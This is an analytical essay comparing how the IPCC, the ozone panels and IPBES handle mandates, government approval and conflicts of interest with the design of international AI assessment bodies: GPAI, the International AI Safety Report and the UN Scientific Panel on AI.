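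The IPCC had no formal conflict-of-interest policy until May 2011. The policy covers Bureau members, authors, review editors and the staff who support them, and it treats independence and impartiality separately. A financial or professional interest that could impair someone's objectivity counts as a conflict, but a strong opinion does not. The Bureau is supposed to balance opinions by choosing authors who hold different views.

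The need for such a policy became obvious almost at once. In June 2011 critics pointed out that a Greenpeace employee was a lead author of the IPCC's report on renewable energy, and that the report's most optimistic scenario came from a study he had worked on. People can doubt a finding when an advocacy group has an interest in it, just as they can when an oil company does.

### What governments take out

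The most serious dispute over line-by-line approval came in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the summary on cutting emissions. The draft grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had grown. Several developing countries objected because these figures could be used to argue for changing the 1992 climate treaty's fixed lists, which assign countries different duties. The approved summary omitted the figures.

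The section on international cooperation fared worse. Robert Stavins, an economist who led the chapter behind it, later wrote that governments had agreed to the section only after removing almost three-quarters of its text. Each government could object to whatever it found uncomfortable, and the authors had little time to find alternatives. The deleted material remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

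A more recent example is the approval of the 2023 synthesis report, which combined the findings of the sixth assessment. Finland wanted the summary to state that fossil fuels were the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that the line was left out.

These cases are not typical. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* describes a study that compared early drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2014 assessments. Governments had cut large blocks of highly political text in a few places, but most of the summaries became longer and clearer, with more examples. However, the study measured length and readability, and a sentence can become easier to read while losing information. Government approval seems to do little harm to findings about the physical world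 but considerable harm to findings about which countries should do what.

### Does consensus make the findings too cautious?

Some critics think the problem starts before governments see a draft. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". A scientist who raises a false alarm loses more respect than one who underestimates a danger, so a group looking for a statement that all its members can sign will tend to choose a milder one.

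Sea level is the best evidence for this. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues found in 2012 that satellites had measured a rise of 3.2 millimetres a year, while the IPCC's best estimate for the period was 2.0. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out the possibility of ice sheets flowing into the sea much faster, because the IPCC thought the research could not support a number. Readers who missed the caveat could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case.

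Temperature does not fit the pattern of underestimates, since Rahmstorf and colleagues found that warming had closely matched the projections. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions kept growing unchecked. The actual rate was closer to 0.2°C, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than the IPCC had assumed. Critics who search for underestimates will also find more of them than critics who check every projection.

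The evidence suggests that consensus has made findings too mild mainly when scientists understood a process poorly and its worst outcomes were severe. Consensus has done reasonably well where the physics was well understood.

The IPCC has partly corrected for this. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage its authors to describe unlikely outcomes with large consequences, even when they cannot quantify them. The 2021 report gave a likely range for sea level rise and added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. This approach lets authors report an outcome they agree is possible without agreeing how probable it is, and it would also help an assessment of AI's extreme risks.

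### The dispute over the next reports

Since 2024 the IPCC's member governments have been unable to agree when to publish the three main volumes of the seventh assessment. In earlier cycles they settled the timetable within two years, as Carbon Brief's *Why the standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters* shows. This cycle began in July 2023, and in October 2026 they failed to agree for the sixth session in a row, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026).

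Governments disagree about whether the climate panel should publish all three volumes of its assessment by November 2028, when countries in the Paris Agreement will finish reviewing their collective progress on climate change. Many rich countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three out by then. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and others want the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions to come out in 2029.

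The case for more time has some merit. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that researchers in poorer countries struggle to publish in time for the IPCC to consider their work, or to take leave from their jobs to serve as unpaid authors. But the poorest countries mostly argue against more time. The co-chairs offered a compromise with longer review periods, and it failed too. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction but that some of the concerns about inclusion were legitimate.

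The dispute has also affected the panel's funding. The United States, its largest funder, left in January 2026, and the October session ended without a budget for 2027. Opponents of a 2028 deadline wanted to approve only part of the budget, which would have limited the panel's work. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* reports that they gave way after China joined the majority, and governments approved about 10 million Swiss francs on 4 December. Governments postponed the decision on the timetable again, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

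Authors have continued to draft the reports in the meantime. Still, the episode shows that government ownership creates a risk of delay as well as disputes over wording, because a government that dislikes a report's probable conclusions can try to make it late.

### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty requires its members to review those limits at least every four years, using expert advice. Three panels now provide that advice: one on the science of the ozone layer, one on the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and one, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, on substitutes for the chemicals and their costs.

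The experts on the ozone panels finish their reports themselves, without line-by-line approval from governments, which then argue about what to do. This is possible partly because the panels answer to a treaty whose members have already agreed on a goal and need advice on how fast they can reach it.

The technology panel also includes people from the industries that make or use the chemicals. They know whether a substitute works in a factory, which academics often do not. For example, the treaty allowed countries to ask for exemptions from the ban on methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. A committee of experts checked whether the farmers had a workable alternative and recommended how much to exempt, and then governments decided. The IPCC does not make recommendations this specific.

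The danger is that the person who best understands an alternative may also profit from an exemption. Governments adopted stricter disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules for the technology panel in 2012. The experts serve alongside people from governments and universities, and they advise on narrow technical questions where others can check their answers.

The original treaty aimed to halve the use of the main CFCs, but within five years its members had agreed to phase them out, partly on the basis of the panels' reports. The treaty has since eliminated nearly 99% of the controlled chemicals. The panels deserve only part of the credit. The phase-out was also easier because a few large companies made most CFCs and some of them expected to sell the replacements.

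### The biodiversity panel

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) dates from 2012. Its founders did not want governments to ignore its work, as they had largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment. In IPBES, as in the IPCC, governments choose the subjects, review the drafts and approve the summaries line by line.

IPBES differs from the IPCC in several ways. A panel of 25 experts, five from each of the UN's regions, oversees the scientific work, while a separate Bureau deals mainly with administration. Authors must consider the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities as well as published research. IPBES also produces many reports on single subjects, such as pollinators or invasive species. A report takes about three years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, or roughly half an IPCC cycle.

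In 2014 the biologist Axel Hochkirch and colleagues objected in *Nature* that employees of Bayer and Syngenta, which make pesticides that may harm bees, were helping to write the IPBES report on pollinators. Governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy for IPBES in January 2015. All three systems tightened their rules on conflicts of interest only after they had been working for some time.

Biodiversity has no single measure comparable to global temperature, and the data are patchy. IPBES was still able to estimate, in its 2019 global assessment, that about a million species were at risk of extinction. Governments drew on that report when they agreed new biodiversity targets in 2022.

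| | IPCC | Ozone panels | IPBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Members of the UN climate treaty | Members of the Montreal Protocol | Members of several biodiversity treaties |
| Who settles the summary | Governments and authors, line by line | The experts | Governments and authors, line by line |
| People from industry | May serve as authors, under conflict rules | Regular members of the technology panel | May serve as authors, under conflict rules |
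| Time needed | Six to seven years per cycle | Four years, with yearly reports on technology | About three years per report |

### Which of these conditions AI shares

Public data did much to make the climate and ozone panels credible. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. These scientists could measure the air without a company's permission, but AI developers hold much of the evidence about their models. A panel that copied the IPCC's review procedure exactly would therefore still be reviewing an incomplete record.

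The climate and ozone panels also write for the parties to treaties, who have already agreed on a broad goal and must make decisions by set dates. AI has no comparable treaty, so a government can welcome an assessment without acting on it. But the lack of a treaty may make the text easier to agree on, because governments fight hardest over sentences that could affect their obligations. It also weakens the case for line-by-line approval, which is justified mainly when governments will later have to negotiate from the same document.

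Most of the IPCC's 2021 climate report is still useful, but AI changes too fast for such a long assessment cycle. The ozone technology panel's yearly updates and IPBES's single-subject reports are better models, although even three years would be too slow for AI.

Climate scientists can also work from well-tested physics. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can list the ways a system might fail and estimate the probability of each. General-purpose AI can fail in ways that nobody has listed. This makes the IPCC's likelihood terms hard to use for many AI risks, since authors would have no sound basis for choosing between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". An AI panel could immediately adopt the IPCC's terms for evidence and agreement, because they don't require probability estimates.

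AI's clearest similarity to the ozone problem is that much of the expertise is in industry. An AI panel that excluded all company employees would lose people who know how frontier models behave. But the makers of CFCs had a reason to help find substitutes, because they could sell them when the world phased out CFCs. A company whose main product is a frontier model has no obvious substitute to sell, so its employees' advice on whether to restrict such models deserves more suspicion than a refrigeration engineer's advice on coolants.

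## Who founded the international AI panels and what they may assess

No treaty on AI settles what an assessment should cover, so the founders of each body have had to choose its questions themselves. Canada and France wanted advice on adopting AI responsibly, while the UK wanted to understand the dangers of the most advanced systems. The UN's 193 member states, which needed a text they could all accept, asked about almost everything except military uses.

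### The panel that Canada and France planned

French President Emmanuel Macron proposed an international panel on AI in March 2018, when he presented France's AI strategy, according to United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*. Canada, which chaired the G7 (a group of seven large, rich democracies) that year, took up the idea.

Canada and France first described the body in June 2018, in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted an "international study group" of government experts, joined by experts from science, industry and civil society. It would analyse scientific, technical and socioeconomic information about AI, and it "must be able to work independently". The proposed group was close to a scientific assessment body in the strict sense.

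The mandate that Canada's Prime Minister published in December 2018 was broader and vaguer. The International Panel on AI would "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI" and produce reports and assessments "at the request of its members". It would also share information, look for gaps in other organisations' work and help countries collaborate. The mandate did not repeat the requirement of independence. Its eight possible themes included privacy, trust in AI and the future of work, but not the safety of advanced systems.

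*The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) reported that Canada and France modelled the International Panel on AI on the IPCC. They borrowed the IPCC's name and ambition more than its method. The IPCC mainly reviews published research, and any UN member can join it. The International Panel on AI would have both reviewed evidence and promoted a particular kind of AI, and its participants would have had to commit to a list of shared values.

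The Government of Canada published that list in May 2019 in *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*. The list included human rights, innovation and democratic values, which would have made it awkward for China to join the panel. It was to have a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and an annual conference of experts. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest. The United States was the only G7 member missing.

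American officials objected to the group. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that it "could be too heavy-handed" and might hold back AI development. She also thought it would duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that the United States had endorsed. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, replied that Western countries needed common rules if they did not want AI used to control their populations, as he said China was doing.

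The first objection was weak because the panel's advice would not have been binding. The second was stronger, and France and Canada partly accepted it by planning for the OECD to support the new body.

The panel was due to start work at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019. Instead, the leaders there acknowledged a proposal for a "Global Partnership on AI", according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) attributes the new name to the Trump administration's wish to avoid any association with the IPCC and climate change. It presents the change as a result of the United States joining, but the name changed about nine months before that. Canada and France may have changed it to persuade the United States to join.

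The United States announced in late May 2020 that it would join the Global Partnership on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said the pandemic had shown the importance of AI that respects privacy and freedom (The Next Web, 2020). According to Brookings, the administration also wanted to influence the new body and build a coalition to isolate China.

### From an assessment panel to a partnership

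GPAI began work on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members. In the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they promised to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" by supporting research and applied activities. Working groups would deal with responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Experts would also study how AI could help with COVID-19. The founders no longer asked for reports that assessed the evidence on AI. The OECD (2020), which hosted the secretariat, said the experts would "conduct research and pilot projects".

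According to Brookings, many of GPAI's experts had expected to recommend policies and take part in international policymaking. But the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. The experts became frustrated, and GPAI produced few useful results.

GPAI's structure made this worse. Centres in Montreal and Paris organised the working groups, so other members felt that Canada and France controlled the work. Governments also find it very hard to fund another government's research centre. GPAI had attracted members by telling them that contributions would be small or voluntary, and the uncertain budget led to high staff turnover. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

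An assessment panel might not have avoided these problems, since it would have had the same founders and probably the same budget. But the change of purpose left GPAI's members without a regular report in which experts had to set out unwelcome findings and disagreements. A project can produce a good data-sharing tool, for example, without anyone having to judge what the wider research shows or how certain it is.

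That gap became obvious after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. GPAI was created partly to build a shared scientific understanding of AI, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). It already had 29 members, a secretariat and a network of experts, yet in 2023 governments commissioned a new assessment of advanced AI instead of asking GPAI for one.

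GPAI did gain from the change. Its membership almost doubled and came to include Argentina, Brazil and Senegal, an expansion Brookings considers its clearest success. It also had the United States, whose cooperation it most needed because most of the leading AI companies are there. A more independent panel might have started without the United States.

The arrangement between Canada, France and the OECD for hosting GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members could not agree on a replacement, so they extended it by six months. A working group then gave them two options, to move the secretariat out of the OECD or to merge with the OECD's own work on AI (GPAI, 2024), and they chose to merge. The OECD (2024) announced the new partnership at a summit in New Delhi in July 2024. It had 44 members and kept the GPAI name.

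The merger gave GPAI a steadier budget and reduced duplication, but it made the body even less like the independent study group of 2018. Under the plan, a plenary of member governments sets the programme of work and must review and approve GPAI's reports before publication. The plenary decides by consensus, so a single government could hold up a report. The leaders of the expert groups can join the discussion but cannot vote. Governments have less control over IPCC reports, because the authors remain responsible for the chapters behind the summary.

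In a Brookings article, Andrew Wyckoff welcomes the merger because it gives experts a direct route to the officials who write OECD recommendations. Wyckoff used to run the OECD's directorate for science and technology, so his preference for the OECD is unsurprising. His argument is reasonable if the aim is to coordinate policy, but it does not help a reader who wants to know what scientists would conclude if governments could not stop them from publishing.

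### The mandate of the International AI Safety Report

About a week before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak proposed a global expert panel to publish a report on the state of AI science. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that the way governments set up the IPCC had inspired the idea, and that every country at the summit had committed to nominate experts.

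The countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI, but its formal basis was only a statement by the summit's chair, published as the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The UK's science ministry commissioned Bengio to chair the report. No country ratified anything, and the UK alone decided how the authors would work.

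This made the process quick. An interim report came out in May 2024, about six months after the summit. Canada and France had taken 18 months just to get from their mandate to the launch of GPAI, and the UN would take 21 months from deciding to create a panel to the panel's first report.

It also gave the report a narrow subject. Bengio's *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* describes a synthesis of evidence on the safety of current and anticipated general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task. The interim report covered what these systems could do, how well researchers could test them and reduce their risks, and what harm they might cause through misuse or their effects on society.

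It left out single-purpose systems, such as facial recognition and video recommendation algorithms, although Pouget and colleagues point out that these already have large effects. It also did not treat AI's benefits as a separate subject. Ireland's representative on the expert advisory panel recorded a dissent, objecting that the report's general tone was "excessively negative".

The tone was worrying partly because the assignment was to describe risks. Such a document will worry readers even if it treats each risk fairly, and someone who reads nothing else may get a distorted picture of the technology. But readers don't expect a report on a drug's side effects to spend half its pages on the drug's benefits. The narrow subject is defensible as long as readers know about it and can read about the benefits of AI elsewhere.

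The founders gave the authors some freedom to interpret the subject, which Bengio and colleagues used to narrow the second full edition to frontier risks. No government had to approve the change, whereas the IPCC's members would have had to approve a new outline.

The report's original mandate lasted one year. Pouget and colleagues wanted the work to continue and considered three possible hosts. The network of AI safety institutes was the natural successor, but its own future was uncertain. The OECD had done similar work well, but its membership was fairly exclusive. The International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation of scientific bodies, would bring less political baggage but had weaker funding. Pouget and colleagues also advised the UK to keep the report going until another arrangement was ready.

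The UK's support for the report survived the change of government in July 2024. But no treaty or UN resolution backs the report, so a future British minister could end that support to save money or please an ally. The other countries that backed the report at Bletchley would then have to find someone else to organise it.

A firmer legal basis would not necessarily make the safety report more secure. The IPCC has one, yet its 195 member governments have failed for more than two years to agree on a timetable. The safety report is exposed to the decisions of one government, but nobody who dislikes its findings can delay the next edition by withholding consensus.

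### The UN Scientific Panel's mandate

UN member states decided to create a scientific panel on AI when they adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024. Negotiators spent much of 2025 working out the details. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, without a vote.

Governments supported it for different reasons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* summarises their statements that day. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, Iraq's delegate stressed fair access to AI, help for countries that lack expertise, and the use of AI for development. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the EU had consistently prioritised the panel's scientific independence.

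The resolution reflects both concerns. The panel must assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, a much broader remit than the one set at Bletchley. The UN General Assembly also wants the panel's work to help countries build their own expertise. At the same time, the resolution lists independence and scientific rigour among the panel's guiding principles and gives governments no right to approve its findings.

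The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others that the same resolution created. Its co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear members' views. The next report is due in time for the May 2027 dialogue in New York, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

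The resolution also provides for thematic briefs, but its wording is unclear. It refers to one annual report "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary", which could mean that the briefs are part of that report. The panel's members take it to mean that they can publish briefs separately. This is the more useful reading, because the panel would otherwise have to wait up to a year to address an urgent subject.

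The panel's members say in the United Nations report that they are ready to take on new tasks from member states. The resolution does not require this, since it lets the panel choose its briefs. Tasks from governments could make the panel's work more relevant, but they could also crowd out subjects that governments would rather not discuss.

Some researchers had wanted governments more closely involved. Pouget and colleagues recommended that scientists and governments write the UN's report together over several years, much as they do at the IPCC. They warned that a purely scientific process under the UN could weaken the treatment of risks and still fail to win governments' political commitment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that would approve the report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not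 reach consensus.

The General Assembly gave scientists a broad subject and let them write alone, so governments influence the panel's work mainly before and after the writing. They defined the mandate and appointed the members, and they can reconsider the arrangement when they review the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. Letting scientists write alone protects individual sentences from governments better than line-by-line approval does, but the panel may still hesitate to offend governments that will soon decide its future.

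### The military exclusion

The clearest limit on the panel's mandate is that it may not deal with military AI. Negotiators made this limit stricter from draft to draft. A June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly's resolution mentioned it only in describing the Global Digital Compact, whose commitments apply to the "non-military domain". The next draft, of 24 June, said that the resolution itself did not cover the military use of AI, but the panel's members could perhaps still have argued that they were free to study it.

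The draft of 17 July removed that possibility by also limiting "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain, and the UN General Assembly kept this wording in the final resolution. The limit appears in the preamble, which gives background, and not in the numbered paragraphs that contain the resolution's decisions, but the panel's members treat it as binding.

They applied it in their July 2026 report, which does not address military applications or lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision). For the same reason, the report places the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies outside the panel's mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain".

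The panel cannot assess how AI might help a state's weapons programme, but it can still discuss a criminal or terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon. The report's executive summary includes biotechnology among the fields in which untrained private individuals might misuse AI.

The line between military and non-military AI is hard to draw, and the resolution does not define "military domain". An experiment showing that a model can guide a beginner through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus, for example, is relevant to both terrorism and a small state's secret weapons programme. Evidence that a model can break into computer networks is also relevant to both domains, since criminals and armed forces attack many of the same systems. Cautious authors may leave out permissible evidence because nobody will criticise them for interpreting their mandate too narrowly.

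There are good reasons for the exclusion of military AI. The major military powers might have refused to accept a panel that could examine their weapons, and the General Assembly would then have had to hold a vote or give up the panel. Much of the evidence on military AI is also secret, so a panel that can only assess existing research would have little to review. Governments already discuss autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons.

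These reasons are more convincing for autonomous weapons than for chemical and biological misuse, where researchers outside the armed forces have produced much of the evidence. Despite the exclusion, governments can read about biological risks in the International AI Safety Report, but most countries had no part in that report. A government that distrusts an assessment run from London may discount its findings on biological weapons, and the UN panel cannot fully confirm or correct them.

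### A narrow mandate or a broad one

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel now partly test two kinds of mandate, one narrow and one broad. Pouget and colleagues make the best case for a narrow mandate. They argue that the risks of advanced AI change quickly, are technically difficult and could be very large, so assessing them requires a group that can work fast and in depth. Each added subject means more experts to coordinate and more points on which governments or authors can disagree. Countries that worry most about safety may also fear that a broad report will dilute the discussion of risks.

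The UN panel's first report covers so many subjects that it has little room for each. Its findings on seven areas take up about 18 pages. Science, health, education and agriculture share roughly two of those pages, and security shares about three with the environment and other systems. The members say they chose some of the most pressing issues and did not try to cover everything. A health minister will learn from the pages on health that AI can help detect breast cancer, but not much about whether to buy such a system for a hospital with few radiologists.

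The report was preliminary and written in a short time, so later editions may go deeper. But a 40-member panel with this mandate will always have fewer specialists per subject than a panel of the same size that studies only safety.

The best argument for a broad mandate is that governments have to weigh benefits and risks together, because both often come from the same product. The UN panel's members give an example from medicine. General-purpose AI can reduce the time clinics spend on paperwork, where the results are fairly easy to check. But people may also rely on the same kind of system for a diagnosis, and about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. A minister deciding where to allow the technology needs to know about both the time saved and the bad diagnoses, and a report limited to either benefits or risks would leave one of them out.

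A broad mandate also gives more countries a reason to pay attention. Pouget and colleagues note that many governments, including those of China, France and poorer countries, worry at least as much about missing out on AI as about its dangers. These governments may see a panel that studies only extreme risks as serving the priorities of a few rich countries. Global Observatory likewise expects a panel that covers both benefits and risks to help states with different views of AI cooperate, although it calls covering both every year a "monumental" task.

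A broad mandate probably does more to get governments to accept an assessment, while a narrow one does more to make it useful on hard technical questions. That favours keeping both bodies, as long as the UN panel does not try to match the safety report's depth on frontier risks and the safety report does not try to cover all of AI. Thematic briefs could give the UN panel some of the advantages of a narrow mandate. Its members have so far proposed subjects including the environment, child safety, financial markets and whether existing rules on AI work. None is mainly about the extreme risks of frontier models, so for now governments depend on the safety report for a detailed account of those.

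## How experts are chosen, paid for and kept independent

Because no government approves the UN Scientific Panel's findings, the choice of its 40 members matters more than the choice of authors at the IPCC. The UN chose the members in less than five months. Its rules strictly limit how many can come from one country but allow employees of AI companies and state institutions to serve.

### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

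The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. In its *Open Call for Candidates*, it asked for a form and a CV of no more than three pages, both in English. The work is unpaid, and UN employees could not apply. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and about one in 65 was chosen.

The UN General Assembly asked for a membership with expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and sexes, with "due consideration" for people nominated by governments. According to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Secretary-General António Guterres then sent the Assembly a list of 40 names.

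The General Assembly appointed everyone on the list, despite an objection from the United States. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

The Inquirer reports that an American official criticised "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The complaint has some basis. The UN's FAQ page lists the criteria but not how much each one counted, so a rejected candidate could not tell whether the reason was expertise, region or something else. Governments also voted on the list as a whole, so one that disliked a single name could oppose all 40 or abstain. This left most of the power over membership with the secretary-general and his reviewers.

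An early draft of the resolution would have given governments a larger role. The business association ICC (2025), commenting on that draft, quotes a plan for an advisory committee alongside the expert panel. The General Assembly would have elected the committee's 40 members, with equal numbers from each regional group. The first experts on the panel would have served two years, so that later appointments would be staggered. Governments dropped both ideas. The terms of all 40 experts now end on the same day, so the panel will lose all its experience at once unless the Assembly reappoints some of them.

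No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. A June 2025 draft of the United Nations resolution limited only nationality. The 40 members have 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Tech Policy Press warned that the limits could exclude world-class talent, which is a reasonable worry because so much AI research takes place in a few countries.

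The nationality rule has excluded fewer US-based researchers than it might seem to. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists eight people with posts at American universities, only two of whom sit on the panel as US nationals. The others include an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon and a Senegalese and a Latvian at Princeton. The panel therefore has more of the talent that the rule might have kept out, but its members' workplaces are less geographically spread than their nationalities suggest.

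### How the Safety Report and GPAI found their experts

The International AI Safety Report began with Bengio's appointment as chair. The commentator Peter Kahl writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026) that Bengio had authority over the report's scope and the selection of its writers and senior advisers.

Other governments contribute through an advisory panel. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lists nominees from the 30 countries invited to the Bletchley summit, the UN and the European Union. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, and Brazil a university professor. The nominees advise the chair on the report's content and promote its findings at home. They can object to a passage but cannot block it. Ireland's representative, for example, objected to the tone of the interim report.

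This method is fast, and a chair can assemble writers who work well together. But it depends heavily on one person's judgement of who is worth asking. It can miss good researchers whom nobody in the chair's circle knows, whereas the UN panel's open call gave such people at least a chance of joining.

GPAI relied more on governments. Its members nominated many of the experts, who came from universities, companies, trade unions and civil society. The experts mainly carried out projects, so their outside ties mattered less than they would on a panel that judges evidence about particular companies' products.

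### Members who work for companies

Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies, according to Oweke's count for the Council on Foreign Relations, and all four hold senior research posts. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, and Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist of the software company Salesforce and also a professor at Stanford.

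A broader count of commercial ties would be higher. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own language models. Several of the academics have also founded companies.

Oweke recalls that governments widely agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies. Yet the resolution allows up to two members from each company and doesn't limit the total number from companies. Under that rule, the secretary-general could have proposed 40 company employees, provided they came from at least 20 companies.

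A panel has good reasons to include some employees of AI companies. People who have trained large models know things that rarely appear in published papers, such as how a developer can raise a test score without making a model much more useful. A panel without that knowledge might take companies' results at face value. But employees usually cannot reveal their employers' secrets, so the panel gets their judgement but little of the companies' unpublished evidence.

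They may also hold back, because even without instructions, employees generally know which findings would displease their managers. Oweke points out that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. Four people cannot outvote the other 36 members, but in the panel's working groups one specialist may have a lot of influence over a passage that few colleagues understand.

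A member's employer is still a poor guide to whether a particular statement is biased. In September 2026 a journalist asked Barral, an executive at an AI company, about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI "could kill us all". Barral answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. The panel's two co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, also asked for a calmer debate at the same event. Neither works for a large AI company, so Barral's answer is weak evidence of an executive playing down the danger.

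The European Commission applies a stricter rule to the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act, requiring its experts to be independent of any company that provides AI. MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, describes the panel's pay and disclosure rules in a notice for applicants.

| | UN Scientific Panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 60 |
| Term | Three years | Two years, renewable |
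| Limit per nationality | Two | Three for each EU or associated country |
| Employees of AI companies | Allowed, up to two from each company | Excluded |
| Pay | None | Fees for specific work, plus travel costs |
| Declarations of interests | Members must disclose to the UN | Public |

The EU's experts do work that affects companies more directly than the UN panel's does. Under the call for applications from the European Commission (2025), they advise on which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, a classification that brings extra legal duties. An employee of an affected company would have an obvious interest in that advice. The UN panel makes no decisions of this kind, so an outright ban on company employees would deprive it of expertise and prevent less harm.

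According to MDIA, the EU panel pays experts for particular contributions, while UN members give their time free. A large company can easily let an employee spend weeks on a UN report, but a self-employed researcher or a lecturer with a heavy teaching load may not be able to take on that much unpaid work. The UN panel would have to raise money to pay its members, but paying them would make it less dependent on people whose employers are willing to support them.

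The UN panel could also hear from company employees without making them members, because the resolution lets it consult outside experts informally. It would then need to publish whom it consulted and about what, since companies' influence would otherwise be harder to see than it is now.

### Governments and the Russian nominee

Governments agreed much less about their own influence over the panel. Oweke says his bloc of 134 developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on administration and governance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel.

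Each position also suited the countries that held it. Researchers in poorer countries are less likely to have international reputations, so a government's nomination can help them more. Rich countries could give up formal influence without losing much, since their universities and companies were likely to supply or train many of the experts anyway. Still, the IPCC's disputes over line-by-line approval gave rich countries a good reason to keep governments away from the text.

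The negotiators could not agree on detailed rules and settled for a resolution that Oweke calls "vague". The Council on Foreign Relations explains that at the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of governments decides how to handle conflicts of interest and prepare reports. The UN panel has no such plenary. On the day the panel's members were appointed, the UK's delegate urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and deal with disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking the panel to publish its method.

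The United Nations reports that Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but abstained in the vote because of "serious reservations" about the member Russia had nominated. He said the expert's close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

Neznamov is the panel's only Russian member. According to the UN's list, he is managing director of "human-centric AI" at Sberbank, so he runs part of its AI work, not the whole bank. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The ties Ukraine objected to are real, though a country that has been defending itself against a Russian invasion since 2022 could hardly be a neutral judge of a Russian nominee.

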